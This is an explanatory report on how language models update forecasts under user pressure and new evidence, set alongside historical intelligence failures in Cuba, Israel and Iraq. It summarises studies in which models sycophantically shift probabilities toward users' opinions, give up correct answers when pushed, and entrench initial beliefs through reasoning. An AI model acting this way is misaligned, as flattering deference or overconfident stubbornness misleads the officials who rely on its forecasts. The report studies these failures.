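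When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly for its own forecasts, its answers were too high on every question, by between 13% and 471%. Much of its apparent success in helping people came from a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people seem to have confused with the price of bitcoin. The correct answer was very large, so the assistant helped them by accident when it pushed them toward larger numbers.

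The next table shows the average error in each group, on a scale that makes the questions comparable.

| Questions | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Five, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Dollar–rouble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it is more informative because the Bitcoin result depended on a misunderstanding. The overconfident assistant made little difference on one of the two questions closest to geopolitics and seems to have made forecasts worse on the other.

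The 29% advantage still complicates the case against overconfident advice, because it shows that bad forecasting advice can be better than none. Most of the advantage came from people making fewer extremely inaccurate forecasts. Someone who has no idea how many commercial flights are in the air may guess a number that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, and even a biased assistant can supply a better starting point. Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that discussing numbers with the assistant made people think harder.

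The benefit did not extend to the group's combined forecast, which the researchers measured by the median. Without the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant apparently prevented wild guesses but pulled typical forecasts in the wrong direction. An intelligence service whose analysts all consulted the same overconfident model could have this problem, because their errors would no longer cancel out.

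The trial did not test overconfident probabilities. Preventing wild guesses would probably help less with a question about whether a war will start, because a probability can't be wrong by more than 100 points, while a guess about a quantity can be wrong by any amount. The assistant's errors may also have been easier to notice than ordinary miscalibration, since a forecast of nearly six times as many migrants as usual looks more suspicious than a 95% chance of a ceasefire that should have been 75%.

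No group worked without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either assistant was better than none. The participants were members of the public, not officials who would have to act on the forecasts. On the six main questions, they gave single numbers without probabilities or ranges, so the results don't show whether talking to an overconfident assistant made them overconfident too.

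## Do models hold their forecasts against pressure, and do they move for evidence?

People who ask for a forecast often object to it. An official who has publicly backed a peace plan may tell an analyst that a 70% chance of renewed fighting is far too high. Lowering the number because the principal (the official or institution the analyst works for) wants it lower would be sycophancy. But the official may have seen a report that the analyst hasn't, and staying at 70% in that case would be unresponsiveness.

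Independence means only that the official's wishes don't affect the model's forecast. A model that never changes its forecast may look independent, but it should still take into account what the official knows.

### What an objection should change

Bayes' rule gives the right response to an objection. It uses odds, the chance that a finding is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

odds of error after the objection = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

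The likelihood ratio is how often the official objects to wrong findings, divided by how often the official objects to right ones.

Suppose an analyst reports that a neighbouring army is only holding exercises, and puts the chance that this is wrong at 10% (odds of 1 to 9). If the official objects to every unwelcome finding, right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and an objection leaves the chance of error at 10%. If the official is three times as likely to object when a finding is wrong, an objection raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance of error. The table adds hypothetical rates of objection and shows what the analyst should conclude if the official says nothing.

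| Objects to wrong findings | Objects to right findings | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | – |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4% |

These ratios cover only the official's objection itself. If the official also gives a reason, such as an intercepted order sending the troops home, the analyst should weigh that reason separately, even if the official objects to everything.

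An analyst who ignores informative objections can still have a perfect calibration record. If the analyst rates 1,000 findings as 90% likely to be right, and 900 are right, the analyst is calibrated over the whole set. At the rates in the table's second row, the official objects to 240 of these findings, and 60 of the 240 are wrong. Only 75% of the disputed findings are therefore right, so the analyst is 15 points overconfident on them, which pooled calibration figures would not show.

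Overconfidence also makes a forecaster respond less to evidence, even if the forecaster follows Bayes' rule exactly. If the analyst had put the chance of error at 1% instead of 10%, the same objection would have raised it to only 3%.

### How far does a user's opinion move a model's probability?

A user's opinion may be evidence, so a model that moves toward it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate sycophancy from updating on evidence by asking models for the same probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person believing that the outcome would occur, and with the user believing it. The models forecast how a negotiation or persuasive conversation would end, and judged whether actions were moral and whether they were culturally acceptable.

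All the models shifted their forecasts toward the user's opinion, but by very different amounts. The average shift in log-odds was 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (enough to move a 50% forecast to 54%), 0.40 for GPT-4o mini (50% to 60%), and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model (50% to 76%). GPT-4o mini shifted about four-fifths as much when the opinion was a third person's, so most of its shift was not special deference to the user. The smallest Llama model shifted only when the opinion was the user's.

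Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for the other probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, and used them to calculate what its answer should have been. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the model's answer typically differed from the calculated one by 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by at most 6 points in either direction, so sycophancy was a smaller problem than incoherent updating. Sometimes the opinion reduced the error, because the model had updated too little and the opinion pushed it further in the right direction. The researchers rightly don't count this as better reasoning, since a wrong opinion would have moved the model just as much.

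More recent models differ even more. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 models on 349 claims, with 32 prompts per claim that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Prompts that contained new evidence were screened out. Other language models judged how much belief each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is the slope of the reply's belief against the prompt's, both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

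In ordinary conversation, the leading companies' current flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. If a model would put a claim at 50% for a neutral user, then for a user who seems 90% sure, it would say about 65% with a score of 28 and about 82% with a score of 70. Tasks that take the claim for granted are closer to how officials use analysts, since an official is more likely to ask for a memo on how to exploit a rival's coming collapse than to ask whether the rival will collapse.

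The exact scores depend on which language model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one than on prompts written by another. A score near zero doesn't show good judgment, because a model that ignored everything the user said would also score zero.

Other tests measure how often a model gives up a correct answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), models checked an engineering student's correct solution while the student insisted it was wrong. On problems the models could solve themselves, proprietary models gave in 12.4% of the time, ranging from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and open models gave in 34.6% of the time.

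To respond correctly, a model must also consider who is objecting, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that it made almost no difference whether users called themselves beginners or advanced. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, a wrong answer from a source with a stated accuracy rate, and the models adopted the answer more often when the rate was higher. Officials rarely have a published accuracy rate, so a model advising an official would have to estimate it.

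### Do models move enough for evidence?

The main test of updating on real forecasting questions is EvolveCast, in which Yuan and colleagues matched Metaculus questions with later news items to make 1,613 pairs. A model gave one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the day of the news, with the news item in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in Metaculus users' combined forecast.

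The models' stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) in only 22% to 35% of pairs. The size of the change typically differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 percentage points. When asked only whether the news should raise, lower or not affect the forecast, the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. Giving these models all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, made them agree less often. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can often identify the right direction but change their forecasts too little.

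The evidence that models are inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they move too little. As Jhang (2026) notes in *Hearsay or Fact?*, the EvolveCast paper doesn't directly compare how far the models and the crowd moved. A typical difference of 15 points could come from models that moved too little or too much. In the main test, the model saw only one news item, while the crowd had seen everything published since the question opened, so the crowd had reason to move further. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't move from 60% to 65%.

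Jhang's own experiment controls the evidence more tightly, though it uses everyday scenes, not forecasts. In a typical case, the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, which suggests that it has rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower the probability of rain. Jhang tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 120 or 240 cases. Each case had one new sentence that strengthened the conclusion and one that weakened it. The models gave their probabilities in separate sessions before and after seeing the new sentence, so they couldn't adjust an earlier answer.

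All 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. When the new sentence began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", 13 of the 15 moved less, by 2 to 9 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell by about a fifth, from 25.3 points to 19.9. Part of this drop came from answers that moved in the wrong direction, which rose from 9% to 12% of its answers, so discounting a less reliable source does not fully explain it.

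The way Jhang asked for the probability also affected the results. In one version, models gave five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. In every configuration, this reduced the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell only slightly, to 22.8 points, but the average for OLMo-2, a small open model, fell from 20 points to about 6. A researcher who used only this method might conclude that OLMo-2 hardly responds to evidence. Jhang doesn't say whether any model moved too little or too much, because the dataset gives only the correct direction of movement for each sentence.

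Models can also move their forecasts too much. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that small models forecasting from news treated almost any article on the topic as strong evidence, regardless of who published it.

A model's reasoning may also make it more confident in its first opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using the property of Bayes' rule that forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next change of mind. In the second row of the earlier table, the analyst starts with a 10% chance of error. The analyst should expect an objection 24% of the time, which would raise that chance to 25%, and silence 76% of the time, which would lower it to about 5%. Weighted by how often each happens, these average to the original 10%.

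The researchers took the belief a model expressed at the start of its reasoning and at the end, as judged by another model, and fitted

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

M should be zero for a Bayesian. If M is 0.1, the average change in a forecast is 4 points higher when it starts at 80% than when it starts at 40%. He and colleagues found positive values across many models on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, debates about values and decisions about academic papers. High initial beliefs therefore tended to rise relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment. They also found that higher values of M went with worse Brier scores. The opposite would be expected if M were positive because the first forecasts were too close to 50% and reasoning corrected them. Models' tendency to trust answers that appear to be their own may contribute to entrenchment.

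### Does training against sycophancy make models stubborn?

Most tests of stubbornness count changed answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this measure mixes how far a claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's claim halves the odds that two models give to the right answer. A model that started at 60% falls to 43% and changes its answer, while one that started at 95% falls to about 90% and keeps it. The second model looks less sycophantic by this measure, even if its 95% was overconfident.

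Shapira and colleagues found that models that defer less to users also tend to accept less from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers that users suggested, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also turned down many useful corrections. It may have been surer of its answers from the start.

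Their other experiments don't have this problem, because they change one model at a time. System prompts that told a model to resist the user's opinion also made it less willing to believe reliable sources, although the prompts mentioned only the user. In two open models, the researchers removed the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and software tools, even though their general abilities barely changed. Sycophancy and ordinary learning from a conversation therefore seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms, at least in small models.

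None of these experiments involved training. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization to teach four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to keep a correct answer when a user disagreed without giving a reason. It then measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under such pressure, and how often they corrected wrong ones after seeing a reference note with relevant evidence.

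On a fact-checking dataset, training made Llama-3.1-8B 33 percentage points less likely to yield to pressure but 54 points less likely to correct itself. On questions about obscure people and works, it became 42 points less likely to yield and 10 points more likely to correct itself. Training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. In nine of those 12, the model also became less responsive to evidence in at least one of two phrasings, although the largest loss was 3 points or less in three of the nine. Training for both goals still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

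In an earlier test, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) also found that models became stubborn after fine-tuning on examples of resisting users. These models accepted only 27% to 47% of correct suggestions, while models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method accepted 65% to 80%. However, the users offered no evidence and said they were not sure, so rejecting some of their suggestions may have been reasonable.

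Atwell and colleagues trained their smallest Llama model on the answers that best fitted Bayes' rule. The extra weight it gave to the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds. But the weight it gave to a third person's opinion, which also came without reasons, rose from about zero to 0.66. The training removed most of the model's bias toward the user, but it may have made the model too easily persuaded by other people.

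Training against sycophancy often makes small models stubborn, but the better results show that it doesn't have to. The evidence for large models comes from prompts and comparisons between models, not from training experiments.

No published study appears to have tested whether training against sycophancy makes a model ignore valid objections to its geopolitical forecasts. The closest studies cover only part of the question. EvolveCast measures responses to news but not to pressure. Li and colleagues followed models through the first days of the Iran war and found that they revised their accounts as news arrived, but nobody disputed the models' forecasts. Results on factual questions may not carry over, because there a model only has to keep or replace its answer, and a good reference note usually shows which is right. An official's objection to a forecast is seldom decisive, so the right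 response may be to lower a 90% forecast to 75%. A model trained only on when to keep an answer has not been trained to judge how much to change a forecast.

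## Why is a confident, miscalibrated analyst dangerous even if it resists political pressure?

Politicization means bending intelligence judgments toward what those in power want to hear. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay from the US foreign-policy institute FPRI, calls it the most damaging thing that can go wrong between intelligence agencies and policymakers. But a model that officials could not politicize could still give a 3% chance to events that happen 20% of the time.

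The argument that such an analyst is dangerous has four premises:

1. Independence removes one source of error, the wishes of the principal.
2. Removing that source does not make the analyst's probabilities accurate.
3. A reputation for independence leads officials to trust an analyst more.
4. Officials who trust an analyst check its forecasts less, so its remaining errors affect more decisions.

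The second premise is hard to dispute, because much of the overconfidence in language models seems to come from training, which no official influences. The other premises are claims about how people and institutions behave. Three well-documented intelligence failures offer some evidence on them, although all three involved human analysts.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a precaution such as calling up reserves costs a government 10 and prevents the damage from an attack, which would otherwise cost 100. If the chance of attack is p, doing nothing costs 100 × p on average, so the government should act whenever p is above 10%.

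Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if an attack comes. An analyst gives a 3% chance of attack in each of a series of crises, but attacks follow in 20% of them. The government takes no precaution because it expects to lose an average of 3 per crisis, and it loses an average of 20. If it had ignored the analyst and used the base rate of 20%, it would have taken the precaution every time and paid 10 per crisis. The analyst's advice was worse than none, even though the analyst wasn't trying to please anyone.

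The next table adds three other errors.

| Stated probability | How often attacks happen | What the government does | Average cost | Cost with the right probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | nothing | 20 | 10 |
| 12% | 20% | takes the precaution | 10 | 10 |
| 55% | 72% | takes the precaution | 10 | 10 |
| 15% | 5% | takes the precaution | 10 | 5 |

The forecasts of 3% and 55% are both 17 points too low, so each adds 0.029 to the expected Brier score. Only the 3% forecast harms the government, because only that error crosses the 10% threshold. A calibration score therefore doesn't measure how much harm a forecaster's errors will do. When precautions cost much less than the disaster, the harmful errors are at low probabilities, where overconfidence makes a real risk look negligible.

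Too many warnings also do harm, as the last row shows. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) warned that officials who always hear the worst case will either stop listening or make a bad decision out of fear.

The same numbers show how trust can make errors more expensive. Suppose a politicized analyst makes the 3% mistake in half of all crises, but the government knows the analyst's reputation and follows the advice only 30% of the time, using the base rate otherwise. Each mistake that the government follows costs it an extra 10, so the average extra cost per crisis is

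0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5

An independent analyst makes the mistake in only a quarter of crises, but the government follows this analyst's advice 90% of the time:

0.25 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.25

The independent analyst makes half as many errors, and they do more damage.

However, a trusted analyst's good forecasts also affect more decisions, and might, for example, help officials identify crises that need no precaution. If each good forecast saves the government an average of g compared with using the base rate, relying on the independent analyst does more good than harm when 0.75 × g is more than 0.25 × 10, or when g is above about 3.3. The four premises show that errors affect more decisions when officials trust an analyst, but this trust does harm overall only if the analyst's forecasts, taken together, are worse than whatever officials would otherwise use. On KalshiBench's political questions, Claude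 Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than the base rate, though the difference could have been chance.

### Cuba, September 1962

On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on the Soviet weapons arriving in Cuba. Its drafters, who worked under Sherman Kent, judged that the weapons were there mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government and that placing nuclear-capable missiles on the island would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Missile equipment had reached western Cuba a day or two earlier, according to *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005). An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

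The drafters had held to their view despite warnings from John McCone, the director of the CIA. McCone later recorded in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* that he had told senior officials on 10 August that the shipments might include medium-range missiles, and had raised the matter with President Kennedy later that month. On 10 September he cabled from France that Cuba's expensive new air defences might be there to hide such missiles while the Soviets installed them. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these cables, CIA analysts considered the idea and concluded that the Soviet Union would not risk provoking an American military response.

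Analysts should not change a forecast just because their director has a hunch, and McCone had no source to support his argument. The argument was also weaker than it looks now. The Soviet Union had already sent the same anti-aircraft missiles to other friendly countries, so their presence in Cuba did not clearly favour his explanation. The CIA's inspector general later found that, of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba over six months, eight could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of these eight should have raised the alarm, but that none of those two or three had arrived by 19 September.

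A single estimate isn't enough to show that analysts were miscalibrated, since an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens. Kent later summarized the estimate's judgment as "highly unlikely". The nearest term on today's official US scale, "very unlikely", covers 5% to 20%, so an official who would act on a 10% chance could not have told from the phrase whether to act.

The analysts' reasoning is a better sign of overconfidence than the outcome. Kent wrote that they missed the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba because they could not believe that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would make such a mistake. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a review in the CIA's own journal, found no sign that anyone had tested one key assumption, that Soviet leaders understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro. Khrushchev was also counting on the missiles, once operational, to deter an American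 attack.

An unexamined assumption can make a forecast far too confident even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. Suppose the analysts would have put the chance of missiles at 2% if the Soviets read the American mood correctly and 30% if they misread it. Being 80% sure that the Soviets read it correctly would give

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

Taking the assumption for granted gives 2%, which is almost four times too low.

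The estimate had a limited effect on events. On 10 September, nine days before it came out, senior officials had already restricted U-2 flights over Cuba because they feared the diplomatic consequences of losing a plane. The estimate made the restriction harder to reverse. For more than a month, no flight covered the western end of the island, where the missiles were. A low probability estimate can go uncorrected in this way, because it weakens the case for looking for evidence that would raise it. But political caution was the main cause of the gap in coverage. Kennedy was also already inclined to see the weapons as defensive, so the analysts' view suited him, and this is not a clear example of resistance to political pressure.

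The way Kennedy's advisers treated McCone is some evidence for the third premise. Holland writes that they distrusted him because he was a wealthy Republican and they thought his strong anti-communism might distort intelligence. They discounted a correct warning partly because they thought its source was biased, and presumably they would have listened more to someone they considered neutral. Still, officials can't act on every warning from a senior colleague, and Smith cites a scholarly study that found no general lesson in McCone's dissent.

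### Israel, October 1973

Israel relied on its intelligence analysts far more heavily in 1973 than the United States did in 1962. About 80% of its army were reservists, and military intelligence had promised enough warning to call them up. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, found that the army relied on this promise completely. The army had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold off a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria at the same time. Military intelligence gave its warning at about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October and expected the attack at 6 p.m., but the two countries attacked at about 2 p.m.

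Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis called this "the conception". According to *Enigma*, a former intelligence officer's history of the failure published by Brookings, it came from an Egyptian source close to President Sadat and accurately described Sadat's thinking at the time. Sadat later decided that anti-aircraft missiles would protect his army well enough, and the same source reported the change. But the analysts kept their old view and explained away the huge build-up of forces as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive move in Syria.

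The day before the attack, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told Israel's leaders that the Soviet Union had sent 11 cargo planes carrying people to Egypt, for unclear reasons, and that most Soviet ships had left the port of Alexandria. Both events were very unusual, but according to Ynet, he then said they did not change the assessment that an attack was extremely unlikely. Dissent was also unwelcome in the lower ranks. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* cites inquiry documents showing that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

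Zeira's service had some reason for its confidence. In April 1973, the Egyptian source warned that war would begin in mid-May. Military intelligence rated the probability "very low", and no war came. At a meeting on 3 October, its head of research reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir of this success, and she thanked him for calming her down.

The correct forecast in May should have reassured Meir very little, because being right about one unlikely event is almost no evidence about whether a forecaster's low probabilities are too low. Suppose she had thought it equally likely that the true chance of war in May was 3% or 20%. Peace would follow 97% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, so the absence of war should have raised her belief in the lower figure only from 50% to 55% (0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.80)).

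Israel's main ally, the United States, also came to trust Israel's analysts. On 30 September, the CIA passed on a report that the Syrian army was ready to attack, and the Israelis replied that there was no cause for concern. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, later said that American officials had assumed "the Israelis know best". This supports the fourth premise but only part of the third, because the trust came from a reputation for skill, and nothing suggests that independence from politicians contributed much to it.

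Confidence also reduced the search for evidence, as it had over Cuba. Zeira chose not to turn on some secret listening systems. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues, according to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, that Zeira misled the country's leaders by not telling them so. The decision example shows why a very low forecast discourages checking. Suppose a check costs 4 and reveals whether an attack is coming in time to take the precaution. If the chance of attack is 3%, doing nothing costs 3 on average, while checking costs

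4 + 0.03 × 10 = 4.3

so the check seems wasteful. If the chance is really 20%, checking costs 4 + 0.20 × 10 = 6, compared with 20 for doing nothing. An official who believes the 3% will reject the very check that could have exposed it.

It's debatable whether Israel's analysts were independent. There is little sign that politicians told them what to conclude, but Brookings describes a small circle of analysts and leaders who shared a low opinion of Arab armies and kept confirming each other's views. Leaders don't need to pressure analysts who already agree with them. A language model that learned its assumptions from the same newspapers and books as the officials it advises could likewise resist every attempt to sway it and still repeat what they already believed.

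*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) argues that the forecast mattered less than the inquiry claimed. About 36 hours before the war, Israel's leaders set aside the "low probability" assessment and began to plan for a possible attack. They still didn't call up the reserves, because they expected the regular army to hold. In the decision example, they would have misjudged how much harm a surprise would do, not how likely it was. If they put that harm at 30 instead of 100, they would act only if the probability of an attack was above 33%.

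The inquiry partly supports this. It held that the army's chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up a week before the war, based on the information he had at the time, so a better forecast might not have been enough. But the army had lacked a plan for a surprise attack since long before those 36 hours, and the promise of warning seems largely responsible for that.

### Iraq, 2002: pressure or overconfidence?

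In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons, probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American forces invaded the following year and found that none of this was true. People still disagree about whether the analysts gave in to pressure or were overconfident.

The WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush, found no evidence in its *Case Study* of Iraq that political pressure had influenced the estimate of Iraq's weapons. It considered the analysts' original hypothesis that Iraq had such weapons reasonable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, but found that the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption". The analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

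Most agencies believed, for example, that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, but they can if any evidence would strengthen their belief.

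An earlier mistake in the other direction had contributed to the presumption. In November 1990, US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer, and this influenced their assessments for years. They adjusted for that error and then made the opposite one. Developers run the same risk when they recalibrate a forecasting system on old results.

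A Senate committee had reached the same conclusion about pressure a year earlier (PBS, 2004). The political scientist Robert Jervis, who examined the official inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), largely agreed. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, criticises Jervis for this and says that pressure from the Bush administration clearly played a role.

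Other critics point to the timing of the estimates as a sign of political pressure. According to FPRI, analysts were open about how little they knew until mid-2002. Officials then began asking the same questions repeatedly, and the assessments became more alarming without much new information. No earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons, but the new upper limit was 500 tons, based on the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War. A public version of the estimate left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements between agencies. After publishing their conclusions, the agencies were reluctant to revisit them, even when UN inspectors returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived weapons programme. Rovner (2012) also blames pressure from policymakers for the flawed estimates.

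The Commission's evidence against political pressure is not very strong. It consists partly of every analyst's denial that they had changed a judgment for political reasons, but few people would admit to this, and some might not notice doing it. Slate's *The Big Idea* argues that the Commission's own account of the aluminium tubes shows politicization. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) concluded that the inquiry left the question open.

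Pressure can't explain everything either. The belief that Iraq was hiding weapons was years old by 2002, and intelligence services in other countries shared it. Most plausibly, poor inference led the analysts to hold the belief, and pressure helped stop them from expressing doubts about it. The evidence for the effect of pressure is circumstantial. An earlier Carnegie report, excerpted in Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), said the shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

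If this reading is right, the first premise understates the value of independence. A cautious estimate does little to help officials win a public argument, so political pressure itself causes overconfidence. Independent analysts would probably have kept more of their caveats. But they would still have been far too sure that Iraq had weapons, because they would have had the same unreliable sources and the same habit of explaining away contrary evidence.

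The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from the British government's preparations for the war. In September 2002 it published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. FPRI quotes a member of the prime minister's communications staff who suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government. This person thought unsupported claims would be more convincing if readers knew they came from intelligence. Government staff evidently expected the committee's name to make people trust the claims more. This doesn't show that it did, and the name could have impressed people because it suggested secret information as well as independence.

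The Iraq case is weaker support for the fourth premise. According to an account repeated in Duck of Minerva's post, neither President Bush nor the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate, and the public campaign for war began before the estimate existed. If these leaders had already decided on war, the estimate can't have misled them into it, but it may still have misled others. When the Senate committee published its findings, one senator told reporters that Congress would not have authorised the war with 75 votes if it had known the truth.

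### When many offices use the same model

The WMD Commission also noticed that a steady run of reports on the same subject in the president's daily intelligence briefing seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from a single source. The same could happen if a foreign ministry, a defence ministry and several embassies all consulted one language model and then compared their conclusions.

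Suppose an official thinks war and peace are equally likely, and then reads a report that doubles the odds of peace. The official should now put the chance of peace at 67%. Ten such reports based on independent evidence would raise the odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a 99.9% chance. But if all ten come from one model reading the same news, the chance should stay close to 67%. An official who mistakes them for ten separate opinions would be far too confident, even if the model was perfectly calibrated.

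Averaging has the same limitation. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance, s² (the average squared distance of the errors from their mean), and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of r. The variance of the average forecast's error is

(1/n²) × (n × s² + n × (n − 1) × r × s²) = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging more forecasts shrinks the part that depends on n but not the part equal to r. The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

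| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts leaves 64% of the error variance, so ten offices reduce error only about as much as one and a half independent ones would. This estimate is still optimistic, because the formula leaves out any bias the forecasts share. If every office's model gives 3% to events that happen 20% of the time, the average will also be 3%.

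Recent tests suggest that language models share many errors, though none measured r for geopolitical forecasts. In the 2026 study of the Iran war, all five models wrongly predicted that Iran would abandon its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons. In the 2026 test on Polymarket questions, the errors of four Claude models were more alike on events after June 2025 than on earlier ones. Models from different companies can also share errors because they use the same information. GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench in 2025 followed the market price almost exactly, and any other model that did so would have made nearly the same mistakes.

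GPT-5.1's probabilities that an event would and would not happen should add up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points in a single run. Averaging ten runs reduced the error to about 11 points. If the errors had been independent across runs, averaging would have reduced it to about 7 points, so their correlation was roughly 0.17. The correlation between the model's forecasting errors is probably higher, because this test detects only contradictions. If the model has a mistaken belief about a country, both answers can reflect that belief and still add up to 100%.

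However, the three AI systems that forecast threats to US democracy came from different developers and disagreed sharply on some questions. Combining a few bots also helped in the Metaculus tournament, which suggests that their errors differed, although teams of ten did no better than teams of two.

Human analysts share errors too. Kennedy's leading Soviet experts agreed with the estimate on Cuba, and the CIA accepted Israel's view in 1973. The Agranat Commission blamed part of that failure on Israel's having only one body that assessed intelligence, and recommended creating rivals. Separate offices help only if they reach their own conclusions, however. Brookings argues that the commission's remedy did not prevent another failure in Lebanon in 1982, because the head of military intelligence was unwilling to challenge the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

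Shared errors are also more dangerous because they happen at the same time. Suppose ten allied governments each overlook 20% of threats. On average, two of the ten will overlook any given threat, whether or not their errors are related. All ten will overlook the same threat about once in ten million times if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they all rely on one model, and then no ally will be able to warn the others.

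A model's developer can cause such an error through its choice of training data, reward model and the kinds of question the model may refuse. Every office that uses the model inherits those choices. Some reward models favour confident replies, and some models refuse certain political questions, as DeepSeek's do on China and Taiwan, though users can at least see a refusal. If an update lowered a model's forecasts of coups from 12% to 8%, every government that takes precautions above 10% could drop them on the same day without knowing that the model had changed.

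A model that ignores the wishes of the official using it may still reflect those of its developer, or of the government that regulates the developer. Officials could easily assume that a model independent of them is also independent of its developer and that government. Apart from the refusals, there is no evidence that a developer has deliberately biased a model's geopolitical forecasts, but a small bias would be hard to distinguish from ordinary miscalibration.

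### The case for worrying more about politicization

People who consider politicization the greater danger can accept all of this and still argue that miscalibration is easier to fix. If events to which an analyst assigns a 3% chance reliably happen 20% of the time, a government that knows this can treat 3% as 20%. It will then take the precaution and lose 10 instead of 20.

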